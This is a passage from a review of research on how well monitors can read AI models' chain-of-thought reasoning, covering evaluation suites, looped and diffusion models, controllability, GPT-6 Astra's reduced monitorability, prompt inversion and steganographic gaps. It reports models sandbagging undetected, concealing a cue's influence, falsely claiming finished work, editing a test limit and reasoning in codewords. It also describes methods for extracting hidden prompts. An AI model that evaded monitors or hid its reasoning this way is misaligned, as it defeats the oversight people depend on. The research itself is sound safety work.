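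The researchers compared seven models on the tests that don't require tools. OpenAI's o3-mini scored best for the amount it wrote, followed by GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model came next, roughly tied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning, although its actions alone were relatively revealing. The researchers concluded that most models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

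All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily. The comparison also leaves out Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. All seven models in the ranking have successors, so it is of limited use for choosing a model today.

In the outcome-property tests, monitors that could read the reasoning caught most of the misconduct, and low scores came mainly from false alarms. Some of these false alarms were debatable, because monitors often flagged models that attempted sabotage and failed, which the original labels counted as innocent. The researchers found real misses in only one environment, where the model lacks a working tool or an essential piece of information but claims to have finished the job. They suggest that the model can tell such a simple lie without reasoning about it first.

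The researchers also tracked two models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Average monitorability rose early in training and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway for Codex Max. These changes largely followed the length of the reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that two training runs can't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to monitorability in general.

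A suite like this should also detect drops in monitorability. To test that, researchers trained one model to be hard to monitor in general and another to be hard to monitor on three specific topics. The first model's score fell sharply, but the second's fell on only one of 13 evaluations. A good average could therefore easily hide poor monitorability on specific topics.

### Problems with the released tests

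OpenAI released part of the suite, and in August 2026 some researchers who had been using it published a critique. One of their complaints is that few questions are usable, because the suite discards those where the hint has too little effect on the model's answers. Such questions would make the test trivial. If a hint raises the rate of an answer from 30% to 31%, a monitor needs to flag only one in 31 of those answers to get the maximum sensitivity score.

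The critics ran hint tests on three DeepSeek models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 19% to 24% of 90 questions from the AIME mathematics competition passed the filter, as did 16% to 17% of 445 science questions from the GPQA benchmark. On MATH, a collection of easier problems that the suite doesn't use for hints, only 3% to 5% of 500 questions passed. An AIME score may therefore be based on about 20 questions, and two models' scores may be based on different questions because each model responds to different hints.

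They also object that some of the coding tasks meant to be impossible can be solved. The suite sets the limit on a program's length by dividing the length of a human solution by a factor of 5 to 15. In one task, the human solution has 1,317 characters and the limit is 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct solution with 93.

A stricter version of the tasks uses larger factors and tells the model not to change the tests. Its limits can look absurd. One task demanded a 20-character program where the human had needed 456 characters, and the model decided the limit was a mistake and changed it to 2,000. The critics lean towards calling this cheating, but not the clear-cut kind the test is supposed to produce.

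DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all the checks in 72 of 750 attempts. One of the critics sorted these by hand and found that all 14 successful programs in the stricter version of the tasks with a time limit were genuine. The suite labels all 14 as hacks, so a monitor that correctly judges them genuine is scored lower. For the tasks with a length limit, counting only hacks that the model had no good reason for raised the monitor's g-mean (the square root of the suite's usual score) by about 17 percentage points.

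The faulty labels here make a monitor look worse than it is, while lenient scoring of hints can make one look better. The critique used small models for the hints and only one model for the coding tasks, so the size of the errors in OpenAI's own results is unknown.

The critics want more outcome-property tests because the other two types measure only how well a model communicates its influences and steps, not whether a monitor can catch misconduct. They seem right about what each type measures. But Guan and colleagues point out that better-behaved models will produce fewer examples of misconduct to test on, and they found some correlation between scores on neutral tests and scores on misconduct tests.

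### Reasoning that has to be written down

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that most monitoring failures happen when a model can answer a question without writing anything. Its chain of thought may then be a justification made up after the fact, and it can leave out what determined the answer. The well-known cases in which models follow a hint without mentioning it are of this kind, because a model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning. When a model can't get the answer without writing, its reasoning has to appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. In the group's own tests, which did require written reasoning, monitors caught nearly everything.

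*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) points out a gap in this argument. A model may need to write to solve the task without needing to write about what the monitor is looking for. For example, a model diagnosing a patient might have to convert laboratory values in writing, but take the patient's age into account in a single step that doesn't appear in the text.

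They tested this by having a model sort records of thyroid patients, each with 22 attributes, into ten conditions. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. They then deleted one attribute at a time, sampled at least a thousand chains with and without it, and applied the same calculation as for hints. They considered only attributes that raised the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points.

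In the qualifying cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either attribute as a reason in its chains of thought, according to a language model that judged them. The researchers checked a sample of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them. On a second medical dataset, with 48 possible diseases, the chains of thought also mostly did not mention the influence of sex and age.

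Bürger and colleagues tested whether the attribute affected only the final step, after the written reasoning was complete. They took chains that the model had written without the attribute and found the point where it settled on an answer. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the chain unchanged, and had the model answer from that point. This changed the answers by only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, which the attribute altered without being named as a reason.

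This is good evidence against the simple rule that necessary reasoning is monitorable. However, a plan to sabotage a codebase would probably take many consecutive steps of its own, unlike a slight bias spread over many steps. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work for such plans, and think Emmons's group very likely tested this kind of case. If they are right, monitors may be better at catching elaborate plans than slight biases.

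Their own experiments involve only harmless behaviour and models of up to 31 billion parameters. The score also penalises only omissions, so a model that claimed to be influenced by every attribute would score perfectly. The high scores for other attributes are therefore weaker evidence than the low ones, which such overclaiming wouldn't explain.

### Diffusion and looped models

The necessity argument assumes that long reasoning has to pass through text. Some newer designs let a model do more computation between readable words. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, for example, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. It carries vectors from each pass to the next.

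*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* measures the longest run of computation without a readable intermediate state. This run is 28.6 times as long as in the matching Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time, if the vectors DiffusionGemma carries from one pass to the next are unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if they are readable. The researchers could reduce each vector to the few tokens with a probability above 3% without hurting the model's performance. Most of these tokens were guesses at nearby parts of the final text, which suggests that the vectors are largely readable.

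On the released tests from OpenAI's suite, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4. But the researchers dropped five intervention datasets because at least one model didn't respond enough to the change in the prompt. They also had no results for misconduct, since DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one outcome-property test available. DiffusionGemma wrote its answers in successive blocks, so much of its reasoning still ran from left to right.

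A model can use a reasoning step and then erase it from its final text. In one example, a model was asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes filled in the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 appears in a record of the model's passes over the text, but not in the final version.

A *looped* model runs the same layers several times before writing each token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of loops in two small models called Ouro. They gave each model a cue, such as the user's guess at the answer, and measured how often a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the model had relied on it. The differences appeared when they instructed the models to conceal the cue's influence. These are the scores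 for the smaller Ouro model, which has 1.4 billion parameters:

| Task | 4 loops (default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, scores stayed fairly stable or showed no consistent trend. Changes in accuracy and reasoning length didn't explain the declines. However, eight loops is twice the default, so the result may have more to do with running a model in an unusual way than with looped models in general.

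Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same instruction to conceal, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.8%, and the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. A looped design therefore doesn't automatically make a model hard to monitor. But the models also differ in training, which could have hidden a moderate effect of looping.

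### Hidden reasoning and visible reasoning

When a developer hides a model's reasoning, outsiders can still ask the model to reason in its visible answer. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the two kinds of reasoning in six models and finds that the visible kind is a poor substitute for the hidden kind. They differ in style and content, and for some models, one or two features, such as how often the model backtracks, are enough to tell them apart with over 90% accuracy.

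Visible and hidden reasoning also differ in how much a monitor can catch. In one experiment, models that knew about the monitor tried to underperform without being detected. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47% of the time when it reasoned in the visible answer, compared with 8% when it reasoned in the hidden channel. Reliance on hints was also harder to detect in visible reasoning. An outside auditor who tests only visible reasoning could therefore considerably underestimate how much the developer's monitors can detect.

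### Control over the reasoning

A model that can control what it writes in its chain of thought might be able to leave out what a monitor needs. Researchers measure this *controllability* by giving the model harmless instructions about its reasoning, such as writing in capitals, numbering the sentences or avoiding a certain word. Models have generally been much worse at following such instructions in their reasoning than in their answers, which developers have found reassuring.

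Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, tested whether more controllable models are less monitorable. They gave 12 models eight such instructions and six tests from Guan and colleagues, then calculated the correlation between the models' controllability and monitorability rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

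The relationship between models' control over their reasoning and their monitorability depended on the kind of control. On the physics process test, models that were better at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style were also more monitorable, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at leaving things out were less monitorable, with correlations of −0.55 for avoiding a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person. The pattern was similar but weaker on GPQA questions with hints. On the moral disputes from Reddit, every kind of control correlated with higher monitorability. The relationships on the remaining tests were mostly weak or mixed.

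With 12 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, before correcting for multiple comparisons. None of the negative correlations on the physics and GPQA tests is that strong. Most models also scored close to the maximum on the physics test, so small errors could have changed their ranking. Van Deventer and colleagues treat the correlations as purely descriptive. They recommend separately reporting models' ability to leave things out, because an average over all eight instructions could hide it.

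Comparing versions of the same model gives clearer evidence. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that versions with more control over their reasoning were harder to monitor, even when nobody told them to hide anything. However, hidden tasks that required written reasoning remained easier to catch.

### GPT-6 Astra

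The most recent large change is in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, OpenAI describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decrease, because Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, according to a passage of the card quoted by the technology news site The Stack.

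Astra also has much more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its controllability score is 60.9%, up from 16.1%, according to the trade news site Forkast. The overall score doesn't show how much of the increase is in the ability to leave things out. Gizmodo reports from the system card that, in one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra about a monitor was enough to make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Controllability tests use harmless instructions, so they can't show this reaction to a monitor.

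In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI concludes that Astra-class models "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions". Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that, across its alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This lower rate matters for the overall risk, but it doesn't make the remaining violations easier to catch.

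OpenAI also reports in the system card that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary, apparently unrelated text. It infers that evasion may be a risk mainly on tasks that need little reasoning, which is the necessity argument again. This is less reassuring the more a model can do without writing. Wang and colleagues cite tests by Rohan Subramani and Neel Nanda in which Astra solved multi-step problems, some of them complex, with no chain of thought. If models keep improving at this, more kinds of misconduct will become possible without written reasoning.

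Researchers outside OpenAI don't know why monitorability fell. Wang and colleagues describe two proposed explanations. One is that more capable models may make fewer mistakes while reasoning and so have less to write down. The other is that Astra may use a looped design, as some outsiders have speculated. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that looping alone would cause such a drop, but the models they tested are tiny compared with Astra.

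## How does the cost of recovery grow?

Recovering a hidden fact may be possible but impractical, because the observer may need many outputs from the model, a lot of computation of its own, labelled training examples, or access to more than the text. To some extent, more of one can make up for less of another. For example, an observer who sees the model's probabilities may need one output where an observer who sees only words needs thousands. Researchers have measured how recovery improves with more outputs, computation and access, though only in particular settings. For labelled examples, the studies below make isolated comparisons but don't measure how recovery improves as examples are added.

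### How many answers does it take?

In the earlier example, a hidden fact moves the probability of "yes" from 0.40 to 0.45. If the software always writes the most likely token, the observer sees "no" every time and learns nothing by asking again. If it samples, the observer can ask repeatedly and count how often "yes" comes up.

Suppose the observer collects n independent answers and picks 0.45 if the number of "yes" answers is above some threshold. The count will average 0.40n or 0.45n, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)), where p is the true probability. In a normal distribution, 1% of cases lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, and another 1% lie that far below it. For a 1% error either way, the threshold must therefore be 2.326 standard deviations above the lower average and 2.326 below the higher one:

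0.05n = 2.326 × (√(0.40 × 0.60 × n) + √(0.45 × 0.55 × n)).

Dividing both sides by √n and squaring gives n ≈ (2.326 × 0.987 / 0.05)², or about 2,100. With 2,110 answers, the observer would expect 844 or 950 "yes" answers and would set the threshold at about 896.

If the probability moves only to 0.425, the same calculation gives about 8,400 answers. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the number much less, to about 3,700 for the original shift.

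An observer who sees the probabilities needs only one query. One query can also be enough for an observer who sees only the most likely token, if the provider lets users add a fixed amount to a token's logit (a *logit bias*). Here the logit for "yes" is lower than the logit for "no" by 0.41 in one case and 0.20 in the other. If the observer adds 0.3 to the logit for "yes", the model answers "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second.

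The number of sampled answers an observer needs varies widely in practice. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. If every trial had those probabilities, an observer would need about 53,000 answers to detect the injection. With an explanatory document in the prompt, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, and 14 answers would be enough.

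The calculation assumes that the observer knows which question to ask and what the two probabilities are. Suppose instead that there are 100 candidate questions, and the hidden fact shifts the answer to only one of them. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 1%, the observer needs a stricter threshold for each question, and therefore about 3,550 answers per question, or 355,000 in total. The observer must also be able to rerun the model with the hidden fact unchanged, which someone with only a transcript can't do.

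Researchers also need many samples when they build a test. In an intervention test, they usually don't know how often an answer appears with or without the hint, so they have to estimate both rates. Detecting a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 then takes about 4,200 answers in each condition for the same error rates. Guan and colleagues recommend taking more samples when an effect is close to zero. They had this problem while tracking o3 through reinforcement learning. On a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, its monitorability score fell, but the effect they were trying to measure had also nearly disappeared. They concluded that their score doesn't properly handle questions dominated by noise.

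### Paying for more reasoning

A developer can also spend more computation on each output. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. Guan and colleagues varied this setting and found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitorability seemed quite high at medium and high effort, but it was generally quite low when the model produced only short chains of thought.

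Length helps only if the extra text is informative. When Guan and colleagues trained a model to be hard to monitor in general, its chains of thought at first became much shorter, which explains most of the drop in its monitorability score. Partway through training the length levelled off, but the score kept falling, and some chains consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel".

How much a model needs to write also depends on its size. Guan and colleagues found that a developer could often run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller model can match or nearly match the larger one's capabilities and is easier to monitor, plausibly because it can do less work between tokens and so has to write down more of the steps.

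However, the smaller model uses more computation in total. For example, if it needs a quarter as much computation per token but writes eight times as many tokens, the total doubles. Guan and colleagues call the extra computation from switching to the smaller model a "monitorability tax". It would apply to every request, including the great majority in which the model does nothing wrong.

Recovering hidden information also takes computation by the monitor. When Guan and colleagues had a weak monitor watch a stronger model, letting the monitor reason for longer improved its results. Longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought, which makes sense because the monitor had more evidence to reason about. But it didn't help in every case, and they say only that monitorability "often" improves with the monitor's computation.

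They also asked the monitored model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the model's reasoning from its replies. This improved monitorability substantially in many of their tests, although they call the finding preliminary. The model's answers don't have to be honest, as long as the new reasoning helps the monitor reach the right verdict. This requires more output from the monitored model, and someone has to be able to continue the conversation.

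These experiments show whether monitorability rises or falls when a developer uses more compute, but they don't provide a formula for predicting how much compute a new model or monitor would need.

### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

The resources needed for recovery are easier to compare in *language model inversion*, where an observer tries to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's output. This is because the prompt is an exact right answer, and researchers have tried to recover it with several levels of access.

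In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model, the inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the full list of probabilities that a model assigns to its next token. For Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the inverter recovered 23.4% of prompts exactly. A similar inverter that read a sample of the model's text instead of the probabilities recovered none exactly, although many of its guesses were close. GPT-4 also recovered none exactly when given the top tokens and a few worked examples.

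As with the facts about pictures that Fedzechkina and colleagues recovered, much of the useful information is in the scores of unlikely tokens. In a smaller version of the experiment, Morris and colleagues varied how many of the highest probabilities the inverter could see. They scored it by how well the tokens in its guesses matched those in the true prompts, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Probabilities visible | Token match |
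|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 52.0 |
| All 32,000 | 60.1 |

The top 1,000 tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, but an inverter given only their probabilities does much worse than one given the full distribution. An interface that shows only five or ten probabilities would reveal very little to this kind of observer.

If the interface accepts a logit bias, however, the observer can work out the remaining probabilities. For each token, Morris and colleagues search for the smallest bias that makes it the most likely one, halving the range of possible values with each query. This takes roughly one query per token for each bit of precision, so reading one list of probabilities for 32,000 tokens at 16 bits takes about 512,000 queries.

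### Cheaper probabilities, more steps

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of probabilities an observer needs in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. A model computes all its logits from one final vector, which has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. A suitable set of about as many logits as the vector has entries therefore contains all the vector's information. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that an observer needs about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277.

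The saving makes it affordable to read probabilities at several steps as the model writes its reply. Even at 21 steps, the new method needs fewer probabilities than the old one did for a single step. Nazir and colleagues tested how much the extra steps help with prompts to Llama 2 Chat. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly:

| What the inverter reads | General instructions | Code requests | Helpfulness and harmlessness prompts |
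|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone (2024 method) | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Probabilities at 1 step (2023 method) | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Probabilities at 1 step (new method) | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Probabilities at 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Probabilities at 32 steps | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| Probabilities at 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The inverters were trained on general instructions, so the other two columns test them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. More steps help because a model tends to repeat or paraphrase parts of its prompt as it writes, and some parts appear only late in the reply. The gains level off, and for code requests nearly all the improvement comes by step 32.

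The text-only method in the first row, by Collin Zhang and colleagues, uses about 64 replies to the same hidden prompt. For general instructions, these replies were nearly as useful as one full list of probabilities. The comparison depends heavily on the kind of prompt, with text doing better on code requests and worse on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

Asking a model to reveal its prompt sometimes takes less work than recovering the prompt from probabilities. With the base version of Llama 2, which wasn't trained as an assistant, the best of a set of handwritten requests recovered 61.5% of code prompts exactly, compared with 48.1% for the best result from probabilities. The researchers chose the best request after seeing the results, which inflates its score. None of the requests recovered a prompt exactly from the chat version.

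Success also depends on what is being recovered. Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into prompts and tried to recover them from the chat model's probabilities. They recovered the country 76% to 84% of the time, depending on the dataset, but a person's last name less than 2% of the time. Hidden system prompts are the most obvious target for this kind of attack, but Nazir and colleagues found them much harder to recover than ordinary user prompts. Their method also did worse on Llama 3 Instruct, recovering about a third of general instructions.

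### One reply and a trained inverter

A newer method needs only one text reply. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train an inverter to predict text backwards, from the end of a reply back to a prompt. To make the training text, they have the target model continue from every token in its vocabulary, then reverse the results. They finish by training the inverter on a small set of prompts and replies.

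This shifts the computation from inverting each reply to training the inverter beforehand. For Llama 2, each pass through the vocabulary requires generating 32,000 sequences, which Suhail and colleagues make 64 to 256 tokens long. The observer can then reuse the inverter on any number of replies.

It also has an easier goal, since Suhail and colleagues count an inversion as successful if the reconstructed prompt would lead to a similar reply, even if it isn't the original. This is useful for finding prompts that cause bad behaviour, but less useful for learning what a particular hidden prompt contained, because the reconstruction could omit details that didn't affect the reply.

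### What labelled examples buy

For their main experiments, Morris and colleagues trained inverters on about 2.3 million known prompts. An observer can't always reuse a trained inverter on another model. An inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 75.8 for token match on general instructions, but 43.6 on the 13-billion-parameter version and 43.1 on the 70-billion-parameter one.

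Richer access can make this problem worse. Nazir and colleagues tested their inverter, without retraining it, on Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from another developer. The inverter scored 37.7, compared with 61.0 for the text-only method. They suggest that their inverter had learned features specific to Llama's probabilities, whereas an inverter that reads text relies on more general clues.

A few examples can sometimes improve recovery considerably. When Nazir and colleagues trained their existing inverter on 50 system prompts from each of two collections, its token match rose from 38.3 to 50.7 on one and from 34.1 to 43.7 on the other. None of these studies measured how token match changes with the number of examples, so they don't show what 500 examples would have added, or how many an inverter trained from scratch would need.

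### Seeing a fraction of the activations

An observer may also have only partial access to a model's internals. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu et al., 2026) studies this in models that compress part of the conversation into a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with each token. An ordinary transformer instead stores separate vectors for every earlier token.

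They gave IBM's small Granite-4.0-H-350M model conversations with invented people. Each conversation contained a private fact with four possible values and one of four rules for answering a certain message. The observer saw 8,192 randomly chosen numbers, or 0.149% of the recurrent state. Fu and colleagues also rounded each number to eight bits and told the observer only how many of the bits were ones. They trained a simple classifier on 96 people and tested it on 32 others, then added random noise to the bit counts. The ranges come from two runs, and guessing would be right 25% of the time:

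| Standard deviation of the noise | Private fact | Answering rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.8–82.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 49.4–55.2% | 88.6–90.9% |
| 2 | 36.9–41.7% | 68.8–71.1% |

The same damage to the channel therefore hinders recovery much more for one target than for another. Fu and colleagues also varied how many numbers the observer saw, and found that recovery depended on which numbers they were as well as how many. Labels can make up for a great deal of missing access. When Fu and colleagues used the labelled training examples to choose the most informative numbers, 32 were enough to identify the private fact 75.0% of the time in both runs.

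Delay also makes recovery harder. In a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, a classifier was trained on the state early in a conversation and applied again after 24 more turns that didn't mention the private fact. It was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% for control conversations in which the fact had been replaced.

At the other extreme, an observer may have no access to the text or the activations. In a larger Granite model, the recurrent state affects which parts of the network run on the next tokens, and therefore how long the computation takes. Fu and colleagues estimated that time from the power consumption of the whole graphics processor, and used it to guess the age of the person whose writing the model had read earlier. Their average error for 60 fictional authors was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 for a fixed guess at the median age. With clean software measurements of the time,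 the error was 7.6 years, so estimating the time from power consumption lost little accuracy. However, the power method required 320 seconds of repeated runs for each author, plus time for calibration. In a more realistic setup, where the model kept all its stored information from the conversation, the error was 9.6 years, only modestly better than the fixed guess.

### If the observed model outgrows its observer

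Developers may most need to know how much more computation, output or access the same monitor will require as models become more capable, but this question has the least evidence. These studies contain no scaling law for it, so a developer cannot use them to estimate the increase for a model ten times as capable.

In a small test, Morris and colleagues used an inverter with 60 million parameters on four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.56 billion parameters. The token match stayed between 59.8 and 60.2, so a model 13 times as large was no harder to invert. Enlarging the inverter to 738 million parameters raised the token match on the smallest GPT-2 from 60.1 to 67.5.

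This is mildly encouraging, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the inverters were trained on a million examples with known answers. A prompt is also an easier target than misconduct, because recovering it doesn't require understanding why a step in a proof is wrong or what a piece of code would do.

Guan and colleagues came closer to the real problem by having weak monitors judge the conduct of a stronger model. They found that more effort by the monitor helps, but they did not establish how much extra effort would offset a given increase in the strength of the monitored model, or whether any amount would be enough.

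More computation doesn't reliably make a monitor more accurate. Suppose a monitor is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no case, and its mistakes are independent across attempts. A majority vote over 101 attempts would be right about 98% of the time. But if the monitor fails to interpret the code it is reading, which is a form of elicitation error, it may make the same mistake on every attempt. The majority vote would then also be wrong, despite using 101 times as much computation as a single attempt.

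## Should a claim of monitorability name its observer?

How much an observer can recover depends on its computation, examples and access, so a developer's claim that a model is "monitorable" is vague on its own. The developer can make it more definite in four ways. The claim can refer to mutual information, which is the same for every observer; to a stated class of observers, such as all linear probes; to the best result among several tested observers; or to a single observer, such as a human reader.

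### The encrypted message

Mutual information and the limit it sets on a perfect monitor's gain both have the advantage of covering observers that nobody has built yet.

An output can contain information that some observers cannot recover. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. With RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it takes a private one. Each encrypted text matches only one plain text, so it determines the enemy's plan as fully as the plain text does and has the same mutual information with it. An observer with unlimited computation could work out the plan, but one with limited computation and no private key learns practically nothing.

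By this measure, a model that reasoned in an unbreakable cipher would be as monitorable as one that reasoned in English. Cryptographers avoid the equivalent mistake by asking what an adversary with limited computation could learn.

The same problem affects activations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine replacing every sentence with a unique number. These numbers have the same mutual information with any property of the sentences as the activations of BERT, an older language model, but they are far less useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probes should not measure mutual information, as some researchers had argued they should. Activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself, so by that measure probing them would seem pointless.

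Mutual information is also hard to estimate. Xu and colleagues note that one popular method can't return more than the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch. With 256 examples, its estimate can't exceed 8 bits, even if the true value is 100 bits.

### Information that a class of observers can use

Xu and colleagues start by choosing a class of observers, V. Each observer reads X, such as a chain of thought, and gives a probability for every possible value of the target Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so an observer that gave the truth a probability of 0.5 loses one bit. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any observer in the class can achieve after reading X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without reading anything. The *usable information* is the difference:

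I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Suppose the enemy is equally likely to attack or retreat, and V consists of people who read English but don't have the key. Without the message, they do best by giving each option a probability of 0.5, for a loss of one bit. The encrypted message doesn't change this, so it contains no information they can use. If they could read the plain text and gave the truth a probability of 0.95 every time, their loss would fall to 0.07 bits, and the usable information would be 0.93 bits. If V contained every possible observer, usable information would equal mutual information.

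Decrypting the message therefore increases the usable information from zero to 0.93 bits, although processing can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues call the increase a violation of the data processing inequality, which states this limit. *Data Checklist* (2024) replies that nothing is violated, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about words, because both accept that the mutual information stays the same. Similarly, a model's later layers can make a fact easier to read in the chain of thought than in the activations.

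The definition requires that observers in V be able to ignore what they read, so usable information can't be negative on average, though it can be in individual cases. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) calculates it for each case separately. If the best observer gives the truth a probability of 0.5 without the text and 0.2 with it, the text contributes −1.3 bits. An average could hide a few cases like this in which the reasoning was badly misleading.

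### Which class?

Naming a class of observers lets researchers claim that no observer in that class can recover the information, without claiming that nobody could. Xu and colleagues prove that if a class is simple enough, a sample probably gives a close estimate of how much information the class can recover. The margin of error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. With enough data, researchers can reasonably conclude that no linear probe will recover a target from a given layer. Li and colleagues' definition of monitorability fits this approach because it requires a stated class of monitors.

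However, researchers disagree about how to choose the class. Hewitt and colleagues note that some argue for simple probes, some for complex ones and some for testing a range, and they decline to say which is correct. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. If a linear probe fails, that hypothesis is wrong, but the model may still encode the property in another form.

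For a developer, the natural class of observers might be "current language models", which changes every few months. The guarantees are also much weaker for such a class. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that training a large model doesn't guarantee finding the best observer in its class, so researchers have to assume that the one they found is good enough. Even a correct figure for the best observer could greatly overstate how well the developer's actual monitor performs.

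Frey and Ethayarajh also show how much the class can matter. They studied more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then trained a Llama model to predict those decisions from the listing. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings contained 0.143 more bits of usable information about the decisions, over 40% of the maximum possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information that people could use. The comparison is imperfect because the machine measure concerns an AI agent's decisions and the human measure concerns people's own. Still, someone who monitored these listings only with human readers could have missed the change.

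### With and without the code

Usable information also makes it possible to compare two classes of observers. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to measure *steganography*, the hiding of a message in text that looks ordinary. Older methods compare a suspicious text with a collection of texts known to contain no hidden message. No such collection exists for a model's reasoning, because nobody can certify which chains of thought are free of hidden messages.

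The measure compares a *Receiver*, which can decode the text, with a *Sentinel* of similar ability, which can't. For a model's reasoning, the Receiver is usually the model that wrote it. Both observers answer questions with known answers, first without the text and then with it. Each observer's improvement, for example in accuracy, measures how much information it can use from the text. The *steganographic gap* is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's, and dividing it by the Receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap. If the text takes the Receiver from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.75.

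Anwar and colleagues tested this on models that had to track a coin through a series of flips. They trained one model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another to use four codewords, adding "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When the Sentinel was an ordinary model, the normalised gap on the four-codeword model's reasoning was 0.92, so the Sentinel could use very little of it. When the two-codeword model read the same text, the gap was only 0.29.

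The gap depends on more than the number of unfamiliar codewords. The two-word model faced two new words in that test, as did an ordinary model reading the two-word reasoning, but the gap for the ordinary model was 0.70. A Sentinel's ability can't be reliably inferred from a list of what it knows, so it has to be tested. The gap also narrowed when the Sentinel had more time to reason, and the Sentinel worked out the codewords more often.

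The measure depends just as much on the question the Sentinel has to answer. Anwar and colleagues encoded reasoning with Rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and leaves digits unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the Sentinel had to predict the answer to a maths problem, because the numbers were still readable, but it rose sharply when the Sentinel had to detect remarks about being tested.

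They acknowledge several limits:

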